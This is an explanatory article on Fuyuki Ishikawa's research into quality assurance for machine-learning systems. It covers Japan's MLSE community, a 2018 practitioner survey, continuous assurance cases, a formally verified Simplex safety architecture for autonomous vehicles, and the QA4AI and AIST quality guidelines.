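# Fuyuki Ishikawa on quality assurance and safety engineering for machine learning

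## Ishikawa's career and the engineering problem he took up

Fuyuki Ishikawa is a software engineering researcher at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. His field is quality assurance, the work of checking, and showing others, that a product meets its requirements. Since about 2018, much of his research has concerned machine-learning (ML) systems, software in which at least one part gets its behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. He helped found the Japanese research community on the subject, took part in QA4AI, a consortium that publishes guidelines on the quality of AI products, and led eAI ("Engineerable AI"), a publicly funded research project. All of this work concerns the practical question of how much of what engineers know about assuring software still holds when nobody wrote the rules that the software follows.

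### From formal methods to machine learning

In June 2026, the website of Ishikawa's research group, Ishikawa Lab's *Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering*, listed him as a professor at NII and at Sokendai, a graduate university. Older pages list him as an associate professor, a title he still used in November 2024. He holds a doctorate in information science and technology, according to *石川 冬樹*, his entry in the Japanese researcher directory researchmap.

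His background is in testing and formal methods. Ishikawa (2024), in *研究紹介* ("Introduction to my research"), explains that a tester runs the system and checks whether it behaves as expected, and that the hard parts are choosing what to run and deciding what "expected" means. With formal methods, an engineer can go further and prove mathematically that the system will behave a certain way in every case its model covers. Ishikawa adds that both techniques must reflect what people want to do and what can happen in the real world, so he also works on modelling what quality and safety mean for a given system.

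One strand of the formal work uses Event-B, a method in which engineers start from an abstract model of a system and add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new model is consistent with the last. Ishikawa led a project on keeping such models manageable as they grow. He then combined his older and newer interests in work on self-driving cars. He was one of the lead researchers in a project on the subject funded from October 2016 to March 2022 under ERATO, a programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). His group's papers from those years describe automated searches for driving scenarios that end in avoidable collisions. A 2023 paper applies Event-B to the safety architecture of an autonomous vehicle, and a 2025 one is about repairing the image-recognition part of safety-critical systems. Ishikawa kept using the tools of conventional assurance when he turned to machine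 learning, and in much of his later work he tries to find out which of them still work.

### Deductive and inductive software

Ishikawa begins explaining why they might not function by contrasting tax calculation with driving. Conventional software follows requirements such as "if the customer eats in, calculate the tax at 10%". A programmer can turn that requirement into code, and a tester can check the code against it. Nobody can specify driving this way, because what a car ought to do in traffic does not fit into a finite list of rules.

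He calls the older way of building software deductive, because people start from the purpose of the system, write rules that serve it, and program those rules. Machine learning is inductive, because a training procedure derives the rules from many examples that people supply. Ishikawa, Khomh and colleagues (2018) write in *Summary of iMLSE-18*, a report on an international workshop in Nara, that learned behaviour is opaque and "intrinsically imperfect", and that it is practically impossible to reason about its correctness deductively. That is a large concession from someone trained in formal methods, but the question remained open at the workshop. One of the two accepted research papers, by Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks, was about guaranteeing that a neural network's outputs stay inside a permitted region.

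The contrast combines two difficulties that can occur separately, since a system can be hard to specify fully even when engineers wrote the mechanism that runs it. Ishikawa separates them in his 2024 statement. He says first that driving systems and AI systems are difficult to specify completely, and then that they rely internally on techniques that make a fresh judgement each time, naming both optimisation and machine learning. Testers of a car's route planner built on optimisation, with no learned component, would still lack a full list of correct manoeuvres. Some of the trouble that people blame on machine learning therefore comes from the ambition of the task, and would remain if engineers replaced the neural network with something more transparent.

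In the poster *機械学習システムへのソフトウェア工学の進化* ("The evolution of software engineering towards machine-learning systems"), Ishikawa and his NII colleague Nobukazu Yoshioka (2018) give two examples of how machine learning makes testing harder. Testers normally define the right output for each input and record a pass or a fail. With a learned system there may be no definable right output, and a program with a coding mistake may still produce plausible answers. Testers also save effort by grouping inputs that the program should treat alike and trying only one or two from each group. This depends on similar inputs getting similar treatment, but a learned model can give different outputs for two almost identical inputs.

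Ishikawa talked mostly about the commercial consequences in an interview with the journalist Keiichi Murayama for *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018), a themed issue of the institute's magazine, NII Today. A developer of payroll or tax software could discuss the system's value with the client, work out a cost and sign a contract. With machine learning, the developer cannot say how accurate the system will be until it is built. The usual way of agreeing in advance on what to build stops working because the agreement cannot specify the product's most important property.

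Companies commonly respond by building a trial version, or "proof of concept", and starting the real project only if the trial goes well. Ishikawa thought this helped less than it seemed to. Some teams put too much effort into the trial. A good trial result is also weak evidence of later performance, since a system that does well on trial data may do badly on the data it receives in use. Some of the engineers' worries, he said, begin after the trial has succeeded. The client can then complain that the software is not accurate enough, and the contractor has no specification to point to.

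As a technical remedy, he proposed combining the approaches, with hand-written rules guarding the most critical parts of a system and learned components doing the rest. He also called for a social consensus among clients, funders and users that machine learning will never be right every time. Without it, he warned, accidents with self-driving cars could provoke excessive public reaction and regulation.

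This is an engineer's view, and a client might fairly answer that "nothing is risk-free" does not settle how many errors are too many, or who pays for them. Ishikawa gave no threshold in the interview. He did point out that what people want from software is often too vague to put into words, and that machine learning can deliver some of it without anyone having to specify it, which explains why clients keep buying anyway. The lack of a specification is therefore the source of both the commercial appeal and the assurance problem, and an engineer cannot require a full one without giving up part of what the client wanted.

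### The special interest group

Researchers in Japan had begun to raise the problem around 2015, and by 2017 it was the subject of keynotes and special sessions at software conferences, according to CRDS's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 システム・情報科学技術分野（2023年）* (2023), a review of research trends by JST's strategy centre. In January 2018 Ishikawa, Yoshioka, Maruyama and Takeo Imai organised a workshop session to argue for a new discipline of "machine learning engineering". In the abstract of *機械学習工学* (2018), Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues wrote that traditional software engineering had had "almost no effect" on machine learning systems and that developers were working by trial and error.

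Three months later, in April 2018, the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology set up a special interest group on Machine Learning Systems Engineering (MLSE). Maruyama's keynote *Machine Learning Systems Engineering*, which looks back over five years, dates the community to 2017, before the society formed the group. Ishikawa played a central part in the launch and was chair by that September, according to NII Today's *機械学習のための新しいソフトウエア工学* (2018), the Japanese edition of the interview issue. He wanted a forum where most participants would be engineers from companies.

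In *編集にあたって*, their introduction to a set of magazine articles by leading members of the group, Nogayama and Maruyama (2019) compared the situation with the "software crisis" of about half a century earlier, when projects ran late and over budget and still produced poor software. Decades of research then gave engineers workable methods for gathering requirements, writing code, checking quality and running projects. Nogayama and Maruyama expected machine learning to develop similarly. The comparison is persuasive for project management and tooling but weaker for correctness, because the engineers of the 1970s could usually write down what a right answer was, even when their programs failed to produce it.

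In its first year the group held a symposium in May, regular workshops and the December meeting in Nara, which it ran with SEMLA, a Canadian initiative. The Nara meeting was small, with three paper submissions, and the organisers reported afterwards that the participants had "no common consensus" on how the new field differed from classical software engineering. Yoshioka meanwhile headed QAML, a JST-funded research project, and Ishikawa was one of its team leaders. The project included 18 people from 12 companies and 16 academics from six institutions.

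The group's most substantial product is a book, also titled *機械学習工学* ("Machine Learning Engineering"), which Ishikawa and Maruyama edited and Kodansha published in July 2022. Seven other authors contributed to its 336 pages. The chapters cover development and operation, design patterns, quality, methods for explaining a model's outputs, ethics, and intellectual property and contracts, the subject that had worried Ishikawa's engineers in 2018. Reviewing the book, Ishii (2023) recommended it to engineers who have just been put in charge of an ML system and described it as easy to read in one go. He also noted that it leaves privacy and security to the closing chapter, and advised readers to treat it as a starting point because the field changes so quickly. MLSE has continued since its founders chaired it. Imai led it for a period, and Sugiyama (2026) lists himself as the current chair in *MLOps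 に至るまで*, a set of slides from May 2026.

### What 278 practitioners reported

Soon after the launch, Ishikawa and Yoshioka surveyed working engineers to learn whether they saw the same problems. Their web questionnaire ran in June and July 2018 and received 278 valid answers. They published the analysis in *How do engineers perceive difficulties in engineering of machine-learning systems?* (Ishikawa and Yoshioka, 2019) at a workshop of the International Conference on Software Engineering. Many of the figures appear on an NII poster by Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues, *高信頼な機械学習応用システム* ("Highly reliable systems that apply machine learning").

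The two researchers advertised the survey through the MLSE community, software engineering research groups, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, mailing lists for data scientists, and social media. Manufacturing firms employed 31% of the respondents, software firms 23%, and information processing and service firms another 23%. Educational institutions and internet companies accounted for 6% each. By occupation, 34% worked in research and development and 26% in software development. Only 2%, about six people, worked in quality management or assurance.

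The central question asked how far existing practice carried over to eight activities: making decisions with customers, collecting and managing training data, designing the architecture, testing and assuring quality, operation, debugging, updating, and project management. Respondents could answer that existing ways of thinking hardly work any more and the activity needs fundamentally different ones, or that the thinking still applies but the methods and tools are immature, so that a solution is a matter of time. They could also answer that specialised tools are already usable to some extent, that the ordinary tools will do, or that they did not know. These options are more informative than a scale from easy to hard because they separate a gap in ideas from a gap in tooling, and the two call for different research. The survey also received 127 free-text answers, according to Kalinowski, Mendez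 and colleagues (2024), who review it in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*.

Another question asked which qualities had mattered in respondents' past projects and which would matter in future ones. Respondents could choose several.

| Quality | Important in past projects | Expected to be important in future projects |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing, explainable outputs | 71% | 64.7% |
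| Coping with varied inputs | 37.6% | 39% |
| Appeal, interest and variety of outputs | 29% | 32% |
| Long-term maintenance and changing conditions | 27.3% | 43.9% |
| Safety | 16.3% | 26.4% |
| Security | 11.4% | 23% |
| Privacy | 10.2% | 17.5% |

Explainability leads both columns by a wide margin. This fits Ishikawa's description of the inductive system as a black box, because a client who cannot be shown the rule will want some other reason to believe the output. Safety comes far down the list for past projects, even though almost a third of the respondents worked in manufacturing, which suggests that few of them had yet used machine learning where a failure could hurt someone. They expected that to change in future projects. Maintenance rose by almost 17 percentage points from past to future projects, and security doubled. Part of the rise is due to respondents ticking more qualities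 for the future, about two and a half each compared with about two for the past, but explainability fell despite this.

In February 2019 the researchers followed up with interviews at four companies, two that built ML systems and two that commissioned them. All four were judging the quality of data and models case by case, and the interviews pointed to a need for general criteria. The companies also lacked guidance on which data and models to hand over to the people who would maintain a system, and in what form. It was also hard to find the cause when a model gave a wrong answer.

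The survey's respondents volunteered, and many heard of it through a group whose founders had already declared that traditional software engineering was failing. People who had no trouble with machine learning had less reason to be on those mailing lists. The percentages therefore cannot be used as estimates for Japanese industry, and the half a dozen assurance specialists who answered are too few to represent their profession. The survey also describes 2018, when a typical project trained its own model to predict, recommend or detect something, so it offers little evidence about products built on a large language model that another company trained. It is better evidence of the kinds of trouble experienced people ran into. The changes between the two columns of the table are also more reliable than the percentages themselves, because a bias in who answered affects both columns.

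Surveys with other samples give some support. For *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?* (2019), Wan, Xia and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners and surveyed 342 in 26 countries. They also found significant differences between ML and other software projects in requirements, design, testing and process. Kalinowski and colleagues surveyed 188 respondents in 25 countries between January and April 2022. This was again a convenience sample, made up of whoever the researchers could reach, so its wider geography does not remove self-selection bias. About 67% of respondents named managing customers' expectations as a difficulty, more than any other task. The questions differ too much from those in the Japanese survey to compare percentages, but the answer matches what Ishikawa had said in the 2018 interview about clients, contracts and trials, and most of the engineers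 who gave it worked outside the community that MLSE's mailing lists reach.

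## How far conventional software assurance carries over to learned systems

Ishikawa argues in four steps that conventional assurance does not fully carry over to machine learning. He set out most of the argument in two conference papers in 2018:

1. Conventional assurance starts from a statement of what the system should do and shows, through tests and reasoning about the code, that the program does it.
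2. A learned component has no complete statement of that kind.
3. Nobody can deduce how the component will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.
4. Some uncertainty therefore remains when the product ships, and its developers have to go on managing it.

Untested inputs matter so much because testers cannot rely on one or two inputs to represent each group of similar ones. A model that correctly recognises a thousand pedestrians may still miss the next one. Ishikawa (2018), in *Concepts in Quality Assessment for Machine Learning*, wrote that any assessment depends on the test data, or on what engineers have tried "among an enormous number of possibilities". Ishikawa and Matsuno (2018), in *Continuous Argument Engineering*, went further and called it "impossible" to conclude logically what such a component can or cannot do. They added that these systems often work in the real world, where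 the requirements and surroundings are also uncertain.

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2020) also identify the missing specification as a weak point, using a different standard. In *Engineering Problems in Machine Learning Systems*, they used automated driving to sort the open problems into requirements, design and verification. They found that learned models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness. When they compared these gaps with SQuaRE, a conventional standard for system quality, the missing requirements specification and the lack of robustness had the greatest impact. Their analysis is conceptual and does not count real failures.

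### Assurance cases that change after release

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or dependable. It begins with a broad claim, for example that a car's pedestrian detection is safe enough on city roads. Engineers keep splitting the claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result or a proof. They also write down their assumptions. Many draw the result as a tree in a standard notation, so that a reviewer can challenge a single claim, a piece of evidence, or the way the engineers divided the problem.

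Machine learning causes the most trouble when engineers divide a broad claim into narrower ones. The narrower claims support the broad one only if together they cover everything that matters. In conventional software, engineers can check this against the design, because people divided the program into parts and know what each part is for. A trained network has no such parts, so engineers have to divide the problem by situation instead, and which situations are dangerous depends on the particular model they have trained.

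The NII poster by Ishikawa and colleagues presents an assurance case for an image-recognition function. The main claim is that the function is reliable in the situations where it is weak. The researchers divide this into claims about particular weaknesses, such as foggy scenes, and use experimental results as evidence. An ordinary assurance case has the same structure, but the researchers label this division as probably incomplete, highly fragile, or both. Fog is on the list because somebody thought of it or saw the model fail in it. The list may omit other weaknesses, and new ones can appear when engineers retrain the model or its surroundings change.

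Ishikawa and Matsuno propose treating the validity of the list of weaknesses as a separate claim, supported by data collected while the system is in use. Suppose cars on the road start to miss pedestrians against a low evening sun. The fog experiments are still valid, but the list is now known to be incomplete, so the main claim is no longer supported. The engineers add a claim about low sun, collect images, test the model and probably retrain it. Retraining can also change how the model behaves in fog, so they have to repeat the fog experiments. Ishikawa and Matsuno call this cycle of analysing, managing and updating the argument "continuous argument engineering". They returned to the subject from the perspective of requirements engineering in *Evidence-driven Requirements Engineering for Uncertainty of Machine Learning-based Systems* (2020).

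The cycle works only if somebody notices the failures. A recogniser that misses a pedestrian does not log the miss, so developers must learn of it another way, such as from a second sensor, a driver who brakes, or staff who check a sample of the recordings. If a failure is rare and deadly, the first evidence of it may be an accident. The method suits frequent, minor errors much better than rare catastrophes. It also does not establish how strong the argument must be at release.

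### Testing by attribute

Developers can find some weaknesses before release by breaking down test results by attribute. In the poster's example, artificially enlarging the training data raises overall accuracy from 78% to 82%, but results for particular attributes, such as "red car", show that the model's weak areas have shifted and become more numerous. An assurance case based on the old list of weak areas would now be wrong, even though overall accuracy had improved.

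For this kind of breakdown, engineers have to describe their test data. One record in the poster describes a car-camera image taken at sunrise in cloudy weather. The same diagram lists a weather report as the source of a label, with medium confidence, and 2,000 misty images in the set. Engineers can check such descriptions against a data specification, and repeat the check when something changes.

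In 2019 Ishikawa and his collaborators connected these attributed tests to the assurance argument. They treated the attributes as a partial specification. A developer can't specify what every car looks like, but can require accuracy to stay above some level for every colour of car, measuring colour by hue, a single number. The experiments exposed a weakness that the researchers could not have predicted before testing the trained model. They also built a tool that tracks the current state of the argument.

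This recovers part of the missing specification, but only for attributes that someone thought to record. Combinations of attributes are also hard to cover, since ten attributes with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, and most test sets would miss nearly all of them.

### Proof about the surrounding architecture

In his 2018 interview with NII Today, Ishikawa proposed using hand-written rules to protect the most critical parts of a system. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024), a study first presented in 2023, describes what such protection could look like in a self-driving car. It uses the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches between two controllers. The advanced controller, which typically uses machine learning to plan the car's movements,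 drives whenever this is safe. The baseline controller follows simple rules that engineers can verify.

In their example, the car has to cross two lanes of traffic and stop at a fixed point on the shoulder, with three other vehicles nearby. The researchers divide this into preparing to merge, changing to the middle lane, changing to the shoulder, and stopping. They present the last two in detail. For the stop, the car must always satisfy this condition:

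distance to the target ≥ v² / 2b

Here v is the car's speed and b is a comfortable rate of braking, so the right-hand side is the distance the car needs for a gentle stop. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres. If 40 metres remain, the baseline controller cruises for 15 metres, which takes 1.5 seconds, and then brakes for five seconds over the other 25.

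The researchers built the model in three stages. They began with the controller as a single unit and required it to preserve the stopping condition in every control cycle. Next they separated the two controllers and the decision module. Finally they added the baseline controller's timetable for cruising and braking. They proved that each more detailed model was consistent with the one before.

The researchers discovered the switching rule while attempting one of these proofs, and they never had to analyse the neural network. The rule lets the decision module keep the advanced controller in charge only if the stopping condition would still hold after two more cycles of maximum acceleration. The check covers two cycles because a switch takes effect only in the next cycle, and the advanced controller could accelerate once more before then.

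| What the researchers proved | What they assumed |
|---|---|
| The car always keeps enough distance for a gentle stop at the target | The car perceives its position and speed without error |
| The switching rule preserves this distance whatever route the advanced controller would prefer | The advanced controller stays between zero and the speed limit, and within the car's physical limits |
| The car keeps a safe gap from the vehicle ahead while it moves to the shoulder | The other vehicles travel at constant speed, and a lane change takes a fixed time |

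Some of these assumptions are easy to meet. For example, a simple limiter could keep the advanced controller below the speed limit. The assumption that the vehicle ahead holds a constant speed is harder to accept, because drivers brake. The formula for the safe gap allows for hard braking by that vehicle, but the proof relies on the vehicle holding its speed while the baseline controller never accelerates, so that the gap cannot shrink.

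Perfect perception is the proof's most important assumption, because many self-driving cars use another neural network for perception. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin: engineers would assume a maximum difference between the true and perceived positions, then calculate how much extra distance the car needs. Someone would still have to justify that maximum, and saying that it holds in fog is a claim about how a learned component behaves on untested inputs. The proof removes the need to trust the learned planner, but developers still need the foggy images and monitoring for the learned recogniser.

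The work was also laborious because the model needed real numbers, which the Event-B software supported only through an extension, and the researchers had to complete every proof by hand. They expected better automation to solve this. The general approach does not depend on Event-B. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) introduces a logic designed for such proofs and applies it to the Simplex architecture and a layered version of it.

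### Objections to the premises

Nobody tests even ordinary software exhaustively, since a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Yutaka Oiwa, who works on AI safety at AIST, a Japanese public research institute, accepts this point in the slides *AIエージェント時代の品質と安全* ("Quality and safety in the age of AI agents", Oiwa, 2026). Developers have lived for decades with software whose bugs they cannot eliminate. According to Oiwa, learned systems differ from conventional software in why they work when they do. In conventional safety engineering, developers list the risks, assign a countermeasure to each one, build the countermeasures and confirm that they are all there. They never list every risk, but an auditor can follow the structure, and an engineer can find the part that needs fixing. With a trained model, developers can match the data to the risks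 and test more heavily, but they cannot reliably build the quality in during training.

This objection weakens Ishikawa's argument but does not refute it. Developers of conventional software do not know what it will do in every case, but they have reasons, which other people can inspect, for extending a test result to untested cases. Those reasons may be poor for a large old program that nobody fully understands, so conventional software and machine learning differ in degree.

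Proofs about neural networks more directly challenge the claim that nobody can deduce a network's behaviour on untested inputs. Taken literally, the claim is false, because a trained network with fixed weights is a definite mathematical function. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes methods that exhaustively examine a small region around one input. These methods can prove, for instance, that no slight alteration of a picture within that region changes the network's answer, even though the region contains vast numbers of untested pictures. Both of Ishikawa's 2018 papers cite an early example of this research.

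These proofs do not apply to the fog problem, because nobody can define "every foggy scene with a pedestrian in it" as exactly as a mathematician can define "every image that differs from this one by at most a given amount". Burton and Herd also reported that the methods scaled poorly and that the choice of starting images introduced its own assumptions. Faster provers could ease the scaling problem but would not supply the definition. The lack of a specification is therefore the stronger of Ishikawa's two premises, and much of the difficulty with untested inputs follows from it.

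Machine learning becomes harder to assure as the task and the model grow more complex. Burton and Herd point to earlier work in which Burton and others built a convincing safety argument for a simple learned function. They could do so because they could establish the relevant facts about the model and its environment with high certainty.

For complex systems, Burton and Herd define acceptable safety as a probability:

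Pr[G(i, M(i)) | A(i)] ≥ AC

Here i is the input, M(i) is the model's output, A is the set of assumptions about where and how the system operates, G is the set of safety guarantees, and AC is the acceptable level. Engineers cannot calculate the left-hand side for a car in traffic, because nobody knows how often each kind of input will occur. They measure failures on a sample instead, and then have to argue that the sample is sufficient evidence of what will happen on the road.

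Even with perfectly representative data, developers need about three million encounters without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. If they retrain the model, they cannot simply reuse the old count. Burton and Herd consider this statistical uncertainty easier to deal with than uncertainty about whether the evidence is complete, or whether the engineers have understood the situation at all. In their pedestrian-detection example, the developers do not fully know what counts as a pedestrian. Burton, Herd and Zacchi combine pieces of evidence using Subjective Logic, which lets engineers state how uncertain their opinions are. This makes the confidence behind a claim explicit, but it cannot reveal a kind of pedestrian that nobody considered.

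Like Ishikawa and Matsuno, Burton and Herd want developers to update the safety argument after release, but they put more emphasis on narrowing the problem. A developer who cannot define a pedestrian could require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, and restrict where it operates. Evidence from use may later justify loosening the restrictions or taking the system out of service. Continuous argument engineering needs such responses too, because updating an argument protects people only if a failed claim leads to a change in how the system operates on the road.

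### Language models, agents and AI inspectors

In his November 2024 research statement, Ishikawa extends this reasoning to large language models. He writes that developers need methods that involve their own understanding and feedback. In his view, they do not meet their responsibility for a product merely by having one AI inspect another and trusting the result because both are impressive.

Ishikawa has no objection to AI as a testing tool. His group uses evolutionary computation to generate tests and to suggest corrections to a model's parameters. This search method tries many candidates and favours those that score highly on criteria people choose.

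An AI inspector built from a language model is a learned component without a complete specification, so Ishikawa's argument applies to it too. The inspector may also miss the same things as the model it inspects. But human reviewers have no complete specification either. A developer could plant known faults, count how many the AI and the human reviewers find, and reasonably prefer the AI if it finds more. This is consistent with Ishikawa's position, because the developer would have evidence for the choice. He does not explain how much developers must understand for themselves when a system produces more than they can read.

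Language models also weaken the developer's position because most developers, as Oiwa points out, no longer train a model for their own purpose. They obtain a general one from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and have to protect the product with guardrails, surrounding software that limits what the model can do. Oiwa describes this as, in a sense, a return to conventional software measures, and it is close to what Ishikawa recommended in 2018.

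Oiwa thinks the range of permitted tasks is decisive for agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves. Developers can handle a travel-booking agent to some extent by extending existing methods, even if they cannot see how it plans. An agent that may use any available tool is a new kind of risk, because nobody can list what it might affect. Many existing systems also depend on unstated limits to human behaviour. For example, hotels offer free cancellation on the assumption that no customer will reserve rooms without end, but an agent could. Oiwa suggests building agents for particular domains, keeping them away from irreversible actions, and having them check with a person.

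Current practice falls short of this. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai and Openja (2026) examined the code, tests, settings and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars. They found only partial protection against high-risk actions, and no consistent limits on the model's influence across all the routes through which an agent can act. In the Simplex car, the decision module selects the controller, and one inequality defines a safe stop. An agent that runs code, browses the web and sends messages needs a guard on every route, and nobody has specified a comparable safety condition for many of those actions.

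## Defining quality: the QA4AI guidelines and Japanese national guidance

An engineer who writes an assurance case or sets a minimum accuracy for each colour of car has already decided which qualities matter. For conventional software, engineers can start with SQuaRE, the ISO/IEC 25000 family of international standards, when making that decision. SQuaRE divides quality into characteristics such as reliability, and those into sub-characteristics such as maturity, and supplies formulas for measuring them. One measure of maturity is the mean time between failures, calculated as operating time divided by the number of failures.

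### Adapting SQuaRE to learned systems

In *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) checked which of these formulas stop working when a component learns from data. They had reason to expect that some would, because more than 40% of respondents to a 2018 survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka said that existing approaches did not work for assuring the quality of ML systems.

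Formulas that rely on counting fail most clearly. Functional completeness, for example, compares the number of missing functions with the number specified, so a payroll program that lacks two of its 50 specified functions is 96% complete. But a pedestrian detector has one broad function, "detect pedestrians", which it performs some of the time, so counting missing functions doesn't measure how complete it is. Kuwajima and Ishikawa propose testing by attribute, such as the type of pedestrian or the weather, and counting the parts of the data where the model succeeds. Domain experts would have to choose how to divide the data.

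The resulting score depends heavily on that choice. If a detector passes on eight parts out of ten, it scores 80%. If the experts then split each of those eight parts in two and the detector passes on all sixteen, it scores 16 out of 18, or 89%, although the model has not changed. Readers therefore need to see the list of parts to interpret the percentage.

Kuwajima and Ishikawa also tie each kind of data to a stage of conventional development. They treat collecting training data as part of design, collecting test data as part of setting requirements, and data from operation as evidence of how people use the system. Because a model can both succeed and fail at the same small function, they want each measurement to include an estimate of its uncertainty.

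Other formulas would still be useful, but in 2019 engineers had no accepted way to apply them to a neural network. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program. A neural network has only one, so every network gets the same score however erratically it behaves. Kuwajima and Ishikawa suggest measuring a network's structure, such as the number of layers and parameters, and the stability of its behaviour. SQuaRE also covers the time needed to make a modification, but developers generally can't predict how long a network must train to learn a particular change.

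The two researchers compared SQuaRE with the ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group had published that April, to find what was missing altogether. The standards already covered safety risks, fallback plans and access for disabled people, but not risks to human autonomy, risks from unfair bias or, to the researchers' surprise, privacy. The researchers also wanted to widen "usability" into "collaboratability", since people now let systems act on their own and need to understand and control them. They treated accountability separately, as a duty to keep evidence for every other evaluation.

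The paper names these additional concerns but gives no formulas for them. Standards bodies later proposed similar additions. Komiyama and Mukaiyama (2022), in *SQuaRE 品質モデルの AI へのマッピング* ("Mapping the SQuaRE quality models to AI"), list the changes in a draft of ISO/IEC 25059, the SQuaRE quality model for AI systems. The draft adds user control, transparency, robustness, and the reduction of societal and ethical risks. It also revises functional correctness to allow for a learned component producing errors at some rate. Komiyama and Mukaiyama do not credit the 2019 paper with these changes, and their list of additions does not include privacy.

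### QA4AI and its five axes

SQuaRE's quality models describe a product and its use. The QA4AI guidelines also cover questions that arise during a project, such as whether the team can collect data fast enough and whether the client expects something impossible. In *AIの品質保証* ("Quality assurance for AI"), their introduction to a magazine issue on the subject, Nakajima, Nakatani and Takizawa (2022) describe QA4AI as a voluntary consortium centred on industry. Ishikawa and Yoshioka listed it among their activities on their NII poster in mid-2018, when its members were still working towards guidelines. The consortium published the first edition in May 2019 and later editions in August 2020, July 2022 and April 2025.

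The guidelines are a group product, and Ishikawa helped to present them to other researchers. *Guidelines for Quality Assurance of Machine Learning-based Artificial Intelligence* (Ishikawa, Masuda and colleagues, 2020), a conference paper that took second place in the best-paper awards, lists him first among eleven authors. The first nine names are in alphabetical order, so his position is little evidence of his share of the work. He is also listed first on *QA4AI Guideline for Quality Assurance of AI Systems* (Ishikawa, Ogawa and Nishi, 2022), where the order is not alphabetical.

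The core of the QA4AI guidelines is a set of checklists along five axes. The July 2022 edition had 46 items, according to the list in Komiyama and Mukaiyama's article. *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), a paper by outside researchers, gives a count of 49 for an earlier edition.

| Axis | Items (2022) | What the team checks |
|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | 11 | Whether the data is sufficient, suitable and lawful, and whether the test data is independent of the training data |
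| Model robustness | 10 | Whether the model is accurate, copes with new inputs, and has not got worse after an update |
| System quality | 9 | Whether the whole product is valuable, avoids accidents, and limits the harm when the AI is wrong |
| Process agility | 11 | How quickly the team can gather data, diagnose problems, recover and release improvements |
| Customer expectation | 5 | How much the client expects, and how well the client understands the technology |

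The guidelines apply the axes to five kinds of product: self-driving cars, industrial plants, voice interfaces, generated content such as images, and systems that read printed or handwritten text. *Introduction of QA4AI guideline(VUI)* (Matsu, 2022) outlines the chapter on voice interfaces, whose examples include smart speakers and car navigation.

Suppose a team is building voice control for a car. Data integrity requires the team to check its recordings, because the same words sound different depending on the speaker's sex, the surroundings and the distance from the microphone. Model robustness requires testing whether the recogniser copes with that variety and still does so after an update. System quality covers everything around the recogniser, so the car should not operate equipment because of a misheard word or give the driver too much information at a bad moment. Process agility involves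 quickly adding new words that people start using, such as the name of a new singer. Customer expectation involves agreeing with the client on which mistakes are tolerable. Matsu explicitly assigns only the new words to an axis, but the other checks fit the definitions easily.

For judging mistakes, the chapter offers a five-level scale:

1. The system runs the wrong function. A user asks for music and gets a horoscope.
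2. It chooses the right function but the wrong action. A user asks it to stop the music and it skips to the next track.
3. It performs the right action with the wrong content, such as a song by another singer.
4. The result is defensible but not quite right. A user asks for a summery song and gets one that few people associate with summer.
5. The result is what the user wanted.

Matsu regards avoiding the first three levels as basic quality that users take for granted, and adds that the acceptable level depends on the product. The scale gives a team something concrete to discuss with a client, but it ranks mistakes by how far they are from the user's intention and ignores the harm they do. For example, it treats a car seat that rises when the passenger asks it to recline (level 2) as less serious than an unwanted horoscope (level 1), even though only the seat could hurt somebody. A team that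 relied on the scale alone would therefore get its priorities wrong. The chapter deals with functional safety separately.

The consortium recommends keeping the five axes in balance, which teams can check by plotting their checklist scores on a chart. Customer expectation differs from the other axes because several of its items measure demand. If the client expects the car to obey any phrase, but all the recordings come from a quiet office, the chart will show high expectations beside weak data. The team can collect more recordings or persuade the client to expect less, which is often cheaper. If the model is strong but process agility is poor, the product may work well at launch and then deteriorate as people's vocabulary changes.

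Customer expectation and process agility are also the two axes that Komiyama and Mukaiyama could not map onto SQuaRE. SQuaRE treats customers' needs as an input to the requirements and the development process as an influence on the product, so neither counts as a quality of the product. Komiyama and Mukaiyama think ML systems need both axes because accuracy may decline in use and because developers cannot promise a model's quality in advance, as Ishikawa had pointed out in 2018.

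### AIST's chain from use to data

The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) took a different approach, starting from the user and working inwards. It published the first edition of its Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline in June 2020. In the fourth edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (AIST, 2023), quality has three layers:

- Quality in use is what the whole system should provide to its users.
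- External quality is what the system requires of its learned component.
- Internal quality consists of properties of the component that developers can measure, or assess during design and development.

For a self-driving car, quality in use might include not hitting obstacles in the conditions it was designed for. The object recogniser then needs the external quality of identifying objects correctly in all expected weather and at all expected times of day. To achieve that, developers work on internal qualities, such as how completely the training data covers those conditions. In a share-trading service, the quality in use is profit, the external quality is small errors in price prediction, and the internal quality is the accuracy of the model.

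Developers choose a target level for each of the four main external qualities: safety, performance, fairness and privacy. AI security applies to all four. The chosen level determines what developers must do about the internal qualities. The fourth edition has 14 internal qualities, up from eight in the first, which had only safety and performance as external qualities.

Some internal qualities conflict. Coverage requires enough data for every situation that matters, while uniformity requires the whole data set to resemble the data the system will receive in use. If 1% of driving takes place in fog, a representative set of 10,000 images contains 100 foggy ones. A team that needs 1,000 to test the fog case properly must make its data less representative. The guideline requires the team to weigh coverage against uniformity, and the right balance depends on whether rare accidents or average performance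 matters more.

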